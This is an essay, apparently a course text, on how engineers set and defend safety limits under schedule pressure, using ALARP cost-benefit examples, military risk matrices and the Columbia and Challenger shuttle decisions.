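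The system lowers each worker's yearly risk by 0.0002 − 0.00002 = 0.00018. Over 20 years, with 50 workers, it would be expected to prevent 50 × 20 × 0.00018 = 0.18 deaths. To compare this benefit with the cost, the company needs a value for preventing a death. HSE's checklist gives £1,336,800 in 2003 prices, and Goodfellow (2025), in *CBA to demonstrate ALARP update*, a presentation for British pipeline operators, puts it at about £2m today. At £2m per death, preventing 0.18 deaths is worth £0.36m. The system costs £2m, about 5.6 times as much.

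That exceeds the nuclear inspectors' starting factor of three, but not by enough to show that the company may leave the system out. The checklist warns that inputs to these calculations can be wrong by a factor of three or more. Unless the company has already used the most cautious figures, it would need a ratio more than three times the starting factor, or above nine, to make a convincing case for refusing. The 5.6 is also probably too high, because the calculation leaves out injuries, which HSE expects companies to include.

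If installing the system also delayed the plant's reopening, at a cost of £3m, the total cost would rise to £5m and the ratio to about 14. That is above nine, and above the factor of ten given in HSE's checklist as an unlikely maximum even for an explosion that could kill 20 people. The workers would be in as much danger as before, but the company would now have a good case for not installing the system.

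The ratio would have been lower if engineers had asked for the system earlier. HSE accepts that adding a safeguard to an existing plant may cost more than designing it in, and that an old plant may therefore lawfully remain more dangerous than a new one. A company can thus make a precaution unreasonable by delaying the decision about it. If the system had cost £0.8m at the design stage, for example, the ratio would have been 2.2 and the company would have had to install it.

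### Whether the cost of delay counts

HSE allows a company to count delay against a safeguard, since "time" was one of the sacrifices the court named in *Edwards*. Its inspectors also let the company count the cost of shutting a plant solely to install the safeguard, but the company must look for ways to reduce that cost, such as doing the work during planned maintenance. If lost production is the deciding factor, HSE expects the company to show that better scheduling would not change the result.

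The company must also separate lost production from postponed production. Oil left in the ground while engineers work on a platform can be sold later, so the operator may count the interest on the postponed income and some extra running costs, but not the value of the oil. Suppose the £3m in the example is income that the plant will earn three months late. At 4% a year the interest is £30,000, and the ratio falls from 14 back to about 5.6. How an accountant classifies the income could therefore determine whether the workers get their protection.

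HSE also does not consider whether a company can afford a precaution or whether a project would remain viable. Otherwise, a company that was short of money could be held to a lower standard of safety. Similarly, ORR, Britain's rail regulator, judges each activity separately, so if a precaution is proportionate for one machine, the company must fit it to every such machine, however large the total bill.

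Penalties for late delivery are harder to classify. The company would have to pay them, which is a reason to count them, but it chose the delivery date when it signed the contract. Counting the penalties would therefore let it weaken its workers' protection by promising to finish too soon. The reasoning behind HSE's rule on affordability suggests leaving penalties out.

In an ALARP case, a company can count only the costs it bears itself, not its customers' inconvenience. This keeps companies from inflating their costs, but a public body deciding when to open a bridge should still consider the losses to the people who use it. Delay can also endanger people. Suppose that while the footbridge is closed, people running across the motorway die at a rate of one every ten years. A three-month delay would then cause 0.025 expected deaths, slightly more than the 0.02 from using the bridge for a year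 with a cracked rod.

When a precaution creates a different danger, HSE advises the company to first make the new danger as low as reasonably practicable, and to drop the precaution only if the remaining danger is worse than the original risk. Under this advice, the city should fence the motorway or run a shuttle bus before it uses the danger to pedestrians as a reason to open an untested bridge.

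### Aviation's target for catastrophic failures

Aviation regulators set the limit for each failure by its consequences, so the worse the effect on the aircraft, the rarer the failure must be. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) advised designers to make catastrophic failures "extremely improbable". According to Sassofia (2024), an aviation training company, the European definition of this term is a failure so unlikely that nobody expects it during the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type. This usually means a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour.

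Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 90 million hours in total. A failure exactly at the target would happen 0.09 times on average. But the target applies to each possible failure separately. If the aircraft type had a hundred such failures, all exactly at the target, they would cause about nine catastrophes on average over those 30 years.

No manufacturer can test an aircraft for a billion hours (more than 100,000 years), so engineers calculate the probability from the failure rates of parts and assumptions about how they fail together. A manager facing a deadline can press them to change an assumption. The FAA therefore also advised that no single failure should prevent an aircraft from continuing its flight and landing safely. That rule is harder to weaken under pressure because nobody can meet it by lowering an estimate.

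### The risk matrix and who may accept a risk

The US military's approach concentrates on who may accept a risk. Its system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, sorts hazards by severity and probability. Slides from NDIA, a US defence industry association, reproduce the matrix:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
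| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A high risk can be accepted, but only by a more senior official. The current edition, the US Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), leaves it to separate Defense Department instructions to specify who can accept each level of risk. These have traditionally reserved high risks for the top acquisition official of the service concerned and serious risks for the program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes. The manager of a single programme could accept only medium and low risks. Since March 2007 the department has required risks to be accepted before anyone is exposed to the hazard, so a programme cannot start its trials and get approval later.

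The weak point is the choice of probability term in the first column. A catastrophic hazard is a high risk if analysts call it "occasional" but a serious risk if they call it "remote", and someone closer to the programme may accept a serious risk. A team under pressure has a reason to prefer "remote", so it should define both terms in numbers before it has any hazards to classify.

Senior officials may be under the same pressure as the people below them. The Department of the Air Force is replacing program executive officers with "portfolio acquisition executives", according to its *MPM Version 26.07.21 Now Available* (2026). The Department of Defense's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* gives these executives power to move money and adjust a system's features so that they can deliver "on time and under budget". If they inherit the authority to accept serious risks, they will be judging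 dangers that could make them miss their own targets. Program executive officers also had schedules to keep, so the conflict is not new, but requiring a higher-ranking official's approval protects people only if that official is free to refuse.

### Objections to numerical limits

In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson criticises these methods for adding up benefits and harms as though they all fell on one person. In the chemical plant example, the 50 workers carry the risk while the owners keep the £2m, but the ratio would still be 5.6 if the workers owned the plant. Hansson proposes instead that people may be exposed to a risk only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage.

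The value placed on a death makes the problem worse. HSE explains that it measures what people will pay for a small reduction in risk, not the price of anyone's life. At £1m per death, an average person would pay about £10 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk. HSE took the figure from road safety, so it reflects what travellers would pay to be slightly safer, not what a worker would demand for accepting a 1 in 5,000 risk every year, or whether she would accept it at all.

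Defenders of the bands can reply that the upper limits exist because a sum of costs and benefits does not account for individuals, and that normally no total benefit justifies exceeding them. HSE also lets public concern override the figures. After four young people died canoeing at Lyme Bay in 1993, ministers asked for a consultation on licensing adventure centres. The consultation document acknowledged that the historical risk of death was low, but the public wanted licensing and the government introduced it.

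The reply answers the objection about distribution better than the one about consent. HSE tolerates ten times as much risk for workers as for the public, which is easiest to defend if workers know the danger, gain from the job and could refuse it. Workers who lack that knowledge or choice count as part of the public under Luegenbiehl and Davis's definition, so an employer who hasn't told them about a danger can't justify using the looser limit.

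A company's risk calculation can also omit risk that has moved to other people. The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz (2004) gives an example in *Looking Beyond ALARP*. After the 1974 explosion at the Flixborough chemical works, a less hazardous process replaced the old one, but it used a raw material that another site made by a process as hazardous as the original. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* tells inspectors to deduct any risk a precaution transfers to others, but only as far as the company controls that risk. A company can therefore improve its own risk figures by paying another company to do the dangerous part of the work.

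Hansson's other main objection is that engineers often don't know the probabilities. In *From the Casino to the Jungle* (2009), he uses the term "tuxedo fallacy" for the mistake of treating every uncertain decision like a bet at a roulette table, where the odds are known. If the plant in the worked example is new, the 1 in 5,000 figure may be based on a handful of accidents at older plants, and so be less exact than it looks.

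HSE accepts much of this. It warns that too small a sample of past accidents can mislead, and it does not treat a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there is none. When the probability is unknown, it plans for what could credibly go wrong, for instance by assuming that a suspected carcinogen does cause cancer.

A limit on risk can be a rule instead of a number. In 1993 HSE studied Pinner Fair, a street fair near London that draws about 50,000 people a year. Its inspectors watched the fair and ranked the dangers from "very low" to "very high" without calculating probabilities. One danger was that operators dismantled rides while crowds were still there. The organisers agreed on a series of safety measures, and HSE found significant improvements the following year. A rule that nobody dismantles a ride until the crowd has gone is easy to check and doesn't require an estimate of how many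 people it will save.

### What to write down

On the footbridge, the city's limit of 0.002 deaths a year never changed. The project manager cut the test that would have shown whether the bridge met it. A limit therefore needs a written statement of the evidence that will count, or people can leave it in place while removing any means of checking it. The city could have recorded the following before construction began:

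- The expected deaths from rod failure must not exceed 0.002 a year.
- The laboratory must load a sample rod, with the same weld as the rods on the bridge, two million times without a crack. Nobody may record a shorter test as "passed".
- Only the city council may change the limit or the test, after hearing from an engineer who is not responsible for the opening date.
- The council may make a change because of new information about the rods, the crowds or the test, but not because the project is late or over budget.

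The record should also give the reasons for the test, since an official who doesn't know why it runs to two million cycles may think 500,000 is enough. The FAA's current guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, has a section on justifying assumptions, data sources and methods of analysis. Companies that must submit a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use) would include this reasoning in it.

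The search for evidence must also have an end point. HSE warns of "paralysis by analysis", in which people avoid a decision by continually asking for more information. If the laboratory completes two million cycles without a crack, an engineer who then wants four million should have to show that new information makes the original test inadequate.

A team that follows these rules can still respond to a deadline. HSE allows companies to relax precautions when circumstances change, provided the risk remains as low as reasonably practicable. If two million cycles represent 60 years of use, the bridge will undergo about 33,000 in its first year. The sample rod has already survived 500,000, fifteen times as many. The engineers might judge that margin large enough to allow for differences between welds. They could then ask the council to open the bridge on the announced day while the laboratory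 finishes the test, and to close it on a fixed date one year later if the result has not arrived.

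## How pressure raises risk unnoticed, and the signs that show it

The footbridge manager made one large cut, which anyone who checked the length of the test could find. Safety margins more often shrink through many small changes, each with a sensible reason and no visible harm. A written limit helps only if somebody notices that the work has moved away from it.

### Rasmussen's model

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen gave the best-known account of this movement in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). People have some freedom in how they do their jobs, which he pictured as a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first, the organisation spends more than it can afford; beyond the second, people have more work than they can manage; and beyond the third, accidents happen.

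Managers avoid financial failure by asking for more output at lower cost, and workers avoid overload by finding easier ways to do each task. Both pressures push the work towards the point where accidents happen, though nobody wants one. People constantly vary how they work and keep the variations that save time or effort, so the usual way of doing a job drifts towards that point.

Accounts show a loss as it develops, and tired people know they are tired, but the limit of safe operation may not be visible until someone has crossed it. Backup protections make that limit harder to see. For example, the footbridge's designer might choose slightly thinner rods because the laboratory will test them thoroughly, while the laboratory shortens its test because it believes the rods are thicker than necessary. Either change might be harmless alone, but each relies on a margin that the other has removed.

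A safety campaign moves work back from the boundary of safe operation, but the drift toward it resumes when the campaign ends because the pressures remain. Rasmussen therefore preferred to make the boundary visible and give people practice in recovering near it.

As described in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026), Boeing's development of the 737 MAX fits the model well. Boeing modified an old design because that was faster and cheaper than starting again. Its engineers added software to push the nose down in rare, steep climbs. They later gave the software more authority and let it depend on a single sensor, a kind of weakness that aviation guidance warns against. Each change was assessed as acceptable. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after faulty sensor readings set off the software.

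Rasmussen's diagram has no scale, so managers can't use it to measure how close they are to the boundary. It is also easy to apply after an accident, when everyone knows where the boundary was. Some changes that save money and effort are ordinary improvements, such as dropping a useless inspection. To distinguish such an improvement from a loss of safety, someone has to know what the inspection was protecting against.

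### How a deviation becomes normal

Rasmussen's model explains why people move towards danger. The sociologist Diane Vaughan tried to explain why they don't notice, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of how NASA came to accept damage to the shuttle's booster seals. She called the process the normalization of deviance: a departure from a safety norm comes to count as normal because no disaster has followed. Other writers dispute her reading of that case, but the process can be set out without it:

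1. Engineers decide what a system should do and treat anything else as a warning.
2. Something else happens, and nobody is hurt.
3. The team studies the event, repairs the damage and finds a reason to carry on.
4. The reason goes into the records as a precedent.
5. When the event recurs, the team compares it with the precedent instead of the original design. A slightly worse event now looks like a small change from normal.

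This sequence can happen without anyone being dishonest. Barkett and colleagues contrast it with the "amoral calculator" theory, in which managers know they are breaking a safety norm and decide that the gain is worth it. Replacing a calculating manager might prevent the next accident, but under Vaughan's theory the new manager would inherit the same records and probably reach the same decision.

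The third step is sometimes justified. A team that discovers why a part wears faster than expected may be right to set a new limit for wear. The danger is that a team can fill in the same form to change the limit knowing only that the part hasn't broken yet. A reviewer can tell the difference by asking what causes the wear and how bad it could get.

### Why warnings don't reach the people who decide

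Large projects divide up the work, so the people who see a problem are rarely those who decide what to do about it. Vaughan calls the result structural secrecy. An engineer describes a fault to her group leader, who summarises it for a manager, who has a few minutes to present it alongside many others. Each leaves out what seems settled, and the people making the decision may hear that the fault is under review when the engineer meant that nobody understands it.

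Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had become used to handling small faults informally, without systematic reports. Barkett and colleagues argue that people inside the plant knew about these faults, but that this knowledge never reached anyone with the authority to act on it before the partial meltdown of 1979.

People also have reasons to soften bad news. *Dysmemic Pressure* (McEntire, 2024) applies a model by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel in which one person knows the facts and another makes the decision. The further apart their interests are, the less precise the messages become. An engineer who would tell a sympathetic manager that a part has a 30% chance of failing its test might tell an impatient one only that there is "some risk". If their interests differ enough, her reports carry no information, and the manager is right to ignore them.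 McEntire offers the model as an explanation for several corporate failures but presents no new data to test it.

The burden of proof can also shift without anyone deciding that it should. At first, the people who want to launch have to show that it is safe. After several uneventful launches, reviewers expect to approve the next one and discuss only what has changed. Someone with an old worry then needs new evidence to reopen the question, and the schedule doesn't allow time to gather it. The commission that investigated the Challenger disaster found that NASA had made a contractor prove it was unsafe to launch. NASA did much the same to its own engineers 17 years later.

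### Columbia and the foam strikes

The space shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas on 1 February 2003 as it returned to Earth, killing its crew of seven. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing, and the damage later let hot gas into the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) traces how NASA had come to accept foam strikes.

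Under the original design rules, the tank was not to shed any debris from its critical zone, and the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles had to withstand only impacts of less than 0.006 foot-pounds. Some of the tiles are soft enough to mark with light pressure from a thumbnail. Yet debris hit the shuttle on every flight, and NASA classified the foam strikes as steadily less serious. The most important pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam over one of the fittings that joined the shuttle to the tank.

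| Launch | What happened | How NASA treated it |
|---|---|---|
| April 1981 | Debris damaged Columbia on its first flight, and crews replaced more than 300 tiles | Engineers said they would have struggled to approve the flight if they had known |
| June 1983 | A piece of the left bipod ramp measuring 19 by 12 inches came off | NASA closed the problem after repairing the tiles, with no record of a correction to the foam |
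| December 1990 | About ten areas of foam were missing from the tank | "Not a safety-of-flight concern" |
| June 1992 | A 26-by-10-inch piece came off near the bipod ramp and caused the largest area of tile damage so far | One office called the damage an "accepted flight risk", another said foam loss was not a safety issue |
| 1993, two flights | Foam came off other parts of the tank | "In-family", meaning within past experience |
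| November 1997 | Inspectors counted 308 hits on the shuttle | NASA tried fixes over nine flights, then closed the problem when foam loss had returned to its earlier level |
| October 2002 | A 12-inch piece of the bipod ramp hit a booster | For the first time, NASA did not class a known bipod loss as an anomaly |

Classifying the October 2002 foam loss as an "in-flight anomaly" would have required somebody to solve the problem before the next launch or prove that it did not threaten the vehicle or crew. Managers instead assigned it as an "action", a request to find the cause and propose a correction. The deadline fell after the next launch, and managers later moved it past Columbia's flight as well.

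At a review on 31 October 2002, managers heard the case for launching the next shuttle, Endeavour. One reason listed on a slide was that 112 flights, including three with known losses of bipod foam, had not suffered dangerous foam damage. Three survivals are very weak evidence of safety, because even if one such loss in four destroyed a shuttle, the chance of surviving three in a row would be ¾ × ¾ × ¾, or about 42%.

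The same list included a false claim that the ramp's design had not changed. NASA's safety office also estimated a 99% chance that foam would not come off the same place again. Its calculation left out three earlier losses, counted flights without pictures as flights without losses, and included the right ramp, which had never been known to lose foam. When the Board looked only at flights with usable pictures, it found seven losses from the left ramp in 72 flights, about 10%.

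Endeavour flew and returned safely. Because the October loss was classified only as an action, the rules did not require anyone to discuss it at the review before Columbia's launch, and nobody did. This is a clear example of structural secrecy, in which officials left the problem off the agenda by following the procedure.

### Budget cuts and the February 2004 date

The shuttle programme's budget lost about 40% of its purchasing power in the decade before the accident. Its workforce, including contractors, fell from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002. In 1995 an advisory committee described the shuttle as "a mature and reliable system" and recommended that NASA reduce its oversight. The agency's own safety panel replied that this assumption smacked of complacency. José Garcia, a senior engineer at Kennedy Space Center, wrote to President Clinton that NASA was ending the checks that government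 and contractor teams made on each other's work.

It is hard to show that the cuts caused the accident. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board gave "no straightforward answer" on whether budgets had threatened safety, and a 1994 analysis had called the early reductions a "healthy tightening up". The clearest link is the cameras that filmed each launch. The Board blamed cuts to budgets and camera crews for NASA's declining ability to track a shuttle as it climbed. On Columbia's last launch, one camera site lost track of the shuttle, another was out of focus because of a badly maintained lens, and a third saw only the top of the wing. Engineers therefore could not see the damage, although they knew that foam had hit the wing.

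Schedule pressure came from the International Space Station, which was about $4 billion over budget in 2001. To regain the trust of the White House and Congress, NASA planned to deliver the Node 2 connecting module on 19 February 2004, which would complete the main American part of the station. The date was realistic when managers set it. Delays then used up the spare time, but NASA kept the date. By late summer 2002, it needed to launch ten flights in less than 16 months.

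NASA headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the target launch date of 19 February 2004. Staff reduced some tests, did more tasks in parallel and planned to work through holidays. In December 2002 the programme managers told NASA's head that the launch would most likely fall between 19 March and 19 April 2004, but the target did not change. Several senior managers told investigators there had been no undue pressure. The workforce disagreed, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought the evidence supported them.

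The Board wrote cautiously that the February 2004 date "may well have subtly influenced" decisions on foam. The table supports that caution, since NASA had called foam loss an accepted risk or no safety issue ten years before anyone worried about the date, so the date cannot explain most of the drift. It better explains the final step, because a long investigation in autumn 2002 would have delayed Endeavour, which also had to bring home a station crew nearing its 180-day limit in orbit.

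### The refused requests for images

On 17 January 2003, the day after launch, engineers reviewing the films saw the strike and wanted pictures of the wing in orbit, which the US military could take. NASA engineers and managers made three separate requests. *From Challenger to Columbia* (Murata, 2006) recounts that all three failed because they did not go through the formal hierarchy and the head of the mission management team finally declined to pursue them.

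An informal group of engineers estimated the damage with a computer model called Crater. Engineers trusted the model because it had predicted more damage than tests showed, but those tests used pieces of about three cubic inches, and the foam that hit Columbia was around 400 times larger. The group lacked the official status of a "tiger team", the programme's standard group for urgent problems, so it had no clear place in the chain of command.

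The engineers needed pictures to show that the wing was badly damaged, but managers wanted evidence of danger before they would ask for pictures. Murata quotes the Board's finding that the engineers had to prove the situation was unsafe, rather than that it was safe, as was usual. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email that warned of grave danger and cited a NASA motto about speaking up when something isn't safe. He printed it and showed it to a colleague but never sent it.

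NASA had acted differently in 1988, when debris hit the shuttle Atlantis. Mission control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the robotic arm. Atlantis had lost a tile, and may have survived only because a thick aluminium plate was under the missing tile. Columbia had no robotic arm on its last flight, which made outside pictures more important.

Normalization does not fully explain the refusal, because at least one manager doubted the official reasoning. During the flight, Linda Ham, who led the mission management team, emailed a colleague that the rationale for flying after the October strike "was lousy then and still is". She had attended the review that accepted it. Her inquiries during the flight were mostly about whether the new strike would delay the next launch. Vaughan's theory accounts well for managers who believed foam was harmless, but less well for Ham, who doubted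 the argument and still did not apply her doubt to the shuttle in orbit.

Better pictures might not have saved the crew. Some managers assumed nothing could be done even if they found a hole. The Board disagreed, and described a rescue and a repair that might have worked.

### Experiments on near misses

NASA's records can't show whether lucky escapes cause people to take more risk, because budgets, staff and schedules were changing at the same time. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this with experiments in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008).

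In one experiment, students, NASA staff and contractors read about the manager of an unmanned spacecraft project who, under time pressure, had skipped a peer review and an investigation of a possible design flaw. Different participants read different endings. In one, the mission succeeded. In another, the flaw caused a problem that only luck kept from ruining the mission, and in the third, the same problem destroyed it. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both above the one who failed, although all three had made the same decisions.

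Another experiment tested what people do after escaping harm. Participants controlled an imaginary rover on Mars and had to decide whether to drive through a likely dust storm. Everyone received the same odds that a storm would damage the rover. Most of those who also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed chose to drive, while only a small minority of the others did.

The first result is harder to defend as sound reasoning, because it was clear from the story that luck had saved the mission. In the rover experiment, a participant could reason that a rover with a good record must be tougher than the stated odds suggested. Engineers learn from experience in this way, and more survivals would justify more confidence. But the earlier storms could not justify much, for the same reason that three bipod losses couldn't. Participants had no careers or lives at stake, so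 the experiments show a tendency in judgement but don't measure its strength on a real project.

Both findings match what happened at NASA after each foam strike. NASA counted a shuttle that landed with damaged tiles as a successful flight that needed repairs. If the same strike had hit a weaker spot, NASA would have counted the flight as a disaster and grounded the fleet.

### When deadline pressure helps

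A deadline also makes people decide what matters, and teams without one may spend time on unimportant details. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that aggressive schedules "are often a sign of a healthy institution".

Software engineering has the most useful research on this question, because researchers can count defects and hours across many similar tasks. Miikka Kuutila, Mika Mäntylä and colleagues reviewed this research in *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2020). Most of the better studies found that people under time pressure produced more per hour but did lower-quality work. The pressure usually came from a poor estimate of how long the work would take. The studies' results conflicted, and the reviewers could not say exactly when pressure stops helping.

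Some evidence suggests that pressure helps most when it is moderate. Ning Nan and Donald Harter (2009) studied projects at a large technology company and found that those under moderate budget pressure took less time and effort, while those under very little or a great deal took longer. They expected the same pattern for schedule pressure but did not find it, so their results support tight budgets more clearly than tight deadlines.

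These studies measure speed, effort and defects, which a rare catastrophe barely affects. A team can deliver faster for years, with excellent productivity figures, while the chance of a disaster rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500. Research showing that moderate pressure helps ordinary work is a good reason to set deadlines, but not to shorten a safety test.

### Signs that a margin is shrinking

People on a project can't see Rasmussen's boundary, but they can watch for changes that tend to come before someone crosses it.

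| Sign | What happened before Columbia was lost | Whether it occurs in projects that end well |
|---|---|---|
| Waivers and unsolved problems accumulate | In March 1992 NASA launched with a foam anomaly still open for the first time. In 2002 it let two flights go ahead of a study of the cause | Often, since most complex projects allow some exceptions |
| Teams shorten tests or run them in parallel | Staff did both to keep the Node 2 date | Often, and it can be good planning |
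| Criteria change after results arrive | A type of foam loss that had always been an anomaly became an "action" | Sometimes, when a test has taught the team something |
| People cite past success as proof | Managers relied on 112 flights without serious foam damage | Very often, and a long record is real evidence |
| Objectors have to prove danger | Engineers needed proof of damage to get the pictures that could have supplied it | Probably, but nobody would investigate if the project succeeded |

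All five signs can appear in a project that succeeds. NASA launched Endeavour on the same faulty reasoning as Columbia, and it landed safely. Barkett and colleagues note that cases like theirs, chosen because investigators documented them thoroughly, show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail that found similar patterns in every industry. This suggests the patterns are common, which is a reason not to treat any one of them as a prediction of failure.

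A sign that appears before most disasters can still be a poor predictor of disaster. Suppose it appears in 90% of projects that end in disaster and 50% of those that don't, and that one project in a hundred ends in disaster. A project with the sign then has about a 1.8% chance of disaster, compared with 1% for all projects. An engineer who predicted a disaster every time she saw the sign would nearly always be wrong, and her colleagues would soon stop listening to her. She would still be right to ask for an explanation, because asking takes little effort and a disaster could kill people.

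A waiver is usually less worrying if it has an end date and someone is working on the cause. NASA spent nine flights trying to reduce foam loss after 1997, but it closed the problem when losses returned to a level that the design had never allowed. None of the 113 missions met its debris requirement.

Tests can safely run in parallel if neither depends on the other's result. If a team starts fatigue tests on a weld before another test has shown which weld to use, it may finish on time with results for the wrong weld. The reduced testing at Kennedy was a sign that the schedule was too tight, but it did not cause the accident, since it concerned preparations for the space station and had nothing to do with the foam.

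Changes to criteria deserve more suspicion. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the Challenger disaster, observed that when engineering can't keep up with a launch schedule, people alter the criteria "subtly, and often with apparently logical arguments" so that flights can still go ahead. Reviewers can check whether the argument for a change would have persuaded anyone before the result was known. They can also check whether criteria ever become stricter, as some should if new knowledge is driving the changes.

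A long record of success is useful evidence of safety if the danger would have become apparent by now. The US Office of Technology Assessment warned in 1989 that a shuttle with 98% reliability would have an even chance of flying 34 times without a loss (0.98³⁴ ≈ 0.5). A programme could therefore go years without an accident at a level of risk that no airline would accept. In 2000 a review team told NASA to guard against "the tendency to accept risk solely because of prior success". Two years later, managers cited prior success to justify flying with the foam problem.

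When objectors have to prove danger, the project can no longer catch the other four signs, because each starts as a doubt that people must be free to raise without proof. Managers need some way to limit objections, or one anxious person could delay a project forever. But asking for a picture of a wing is a much smaller step than cancelling a launch. If a team refuses even a small check until someone shows that the danger is real, an engineer can ask what evidence would change the decision and how anyone could get it without the check.

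## Judging with incomplete data: the Challenger launch decision

Engineers often have to judge a danger before anyone has run the test that would settle it. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, had an afternoon and an evening to decide whether the boosters' rubber seals would work in colder weather than any shuttle had flown in. They advised NASA to wait, and their managers overruled them. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch the next morning, and its crew of seven died. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) took testimony from people on both sides, which left an unusually full record of what each of them knew.

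### What the O-rings did

Each booster was a stack of segments filled with solid fuel. Two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, sealed each joint between segments. At ignition, the pressure inside made the casing bulge, which opened a small gap at the joint. The primary O-ring had to move into the gap and block it within a fraction of a second. The secondary ring was a backup, but the same bulging could lift it off its seat.

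After each flight, inspectors took the boosters apart and found two kinds of damage. In erosion, hot gas had eaten into a ring. In blow-by, gas had passed the primary ring before it sealed, leaving soot in the grease between the two rings. Blow-by worried the engineers more, because a ring that doesn't seal gives no protection, even if little of it has worn away.

The worst blow-by in these joints came in January 1985, on a flight that followed several freezing nights in Florida. Morton Thiokol later calculated that the O-rings had been 53°F, colder than on any earlier flight. Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals, found blackened grease along 80 degrees of the circumference at one joint and 110 degrees at another. In *Pre-Disaster Background*, Boisjoly recalls that he told NASA's reviewers he blamed the cold, and that NASA managers made him soften this for the senior boards. According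 to the final chart, low temperature had made blow-by more likely and the next flight might behave the same way, but the condition was acceptable.

That March, Morton Thiokol tested how quickly the rings sprang back after being squeezed. Technicians compressed an O-ring between two plates, brought it to a set temperature and pulled the plates apart slightly more slowly than the gap opened in flight. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with both plates. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F for more than ten minutes.

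A joint had to seal in about 0.6 seconds, so the test results, taken literally, implied failure even on a warm day. Shuttles had flown safely at 75°F, probably because gas pressure in a real booster helps push the ring into place. The test was good evidence that cold slowed the rings, but it couldn't establish the temperature at which a joint would fail. Morton Thiokol's engineering managers thought the results too sensitive to release, and NASA did not see them until July.

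On 31 July Boisjoly warned his vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, that the company risked losing a flight and its crew unless it dedicated a team to the problem. The company formed one but gave it few people and little equipment. A purchase request passed through six to eight people before anyone placed an order, and in October the laboratory was still waiting for an instrument it had needed since mid-September. The engineers lacked data in January partly because their company had not given them the means to collect it.

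In December 1982, NASA classified the joint's seals as a part with no backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, it imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying with the problem unresolved, after finding damage to a similar seal in a booster's nozzle. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, waived the constraint for six flights in a row. The Rogers Commission found that the senior officials who approved launches did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

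### The recommendation to wait

Forecasters expected temperatures as low as 18°F the night before the launch, rising to about 26°F by the planned launch time of 9.38 a.m. Morton Thiokol's engineers calculated that the O-rings would be at 27 to 29°F. They had less than an hour to prepare 14 charts for a conference call that linked Utah with NASA staff in Alabama and Florida.

Boisjoly, in *Telecon Meeting*, reproduces the main charts, which made this argument:

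1. Cold makes the O-rings harder and the grease thicker, so the primary ring takes longer to seal.
2. The secondary ring is a reliable backup only for the first 170 milliseconds after ignition. After 330 milliseconds, it probably won't seal at all.
3. If the primary ring is slow enough, both rings may fail to seal.
4. The coldest flight so far had serious blow-by, and the engineers know of no difference between its joints and Challenger's except that Challenger's will be colder.

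Lund therefore recommended that NASA not launch until the O-rings had reached 53°F.

NASA's managers objected that a flight in October 1985 had also had blow-by, although its O-rings were at 75°F, so cold could not be the only cause. Boisjoly thought cold had made the problem worse, because the soot from the October flight covered a smaller arc and was not as dark as the soot from a colder flight. When the managers asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't, but he knew that the conditions were "away from goodness in the current data base".

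The 53°F limit was hard to defend because it was only the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. The engineers' own charts listed four test firings with O-rings at 47 to 52°F and no blow-by. The engineers discounted these results because technicians had repaired holes in the joint putty before the firings, but not before flights. Mulloy asked whether it was logical that the system had to be at 53°F to fly. He complained that Morton Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April. His last point was weak because all 24 flights, including some in January, had met the proposed limit.

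Allan McDonald, Morton Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, made a simpler argument. He understood that NASA had qualified the booster for use only between 40 and 90°F. He could see why NASA might dispute a 53°F minimum, but not how it could accept a launch below 40°F. Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which was 55°F. McDonald thought this absurd, since so much fuel insulates itself and would barely cool even if the booster stood for hours at 100 below zero. His argument did not depend on comparing two damaged flights, but his colleagues in Utah were off the line when he made it to NASA's managers.

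### The caucus and the reversal

George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by Morton Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Joe Kilminster, the Morton Thiokol vice-president in charge of the boosters, then asked for five minutes off the line, but the discussion took half an hour. Jerald Mason, the senior manager, opened it by saying they had to make a management decision.

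Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing. Thompson sketched the joint for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot from the two flights. Both stopped when they felt nobody was listening. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund, Mason, Kilminster and a fourth manager did not poll the engineers before agreeing to recommend the launch.

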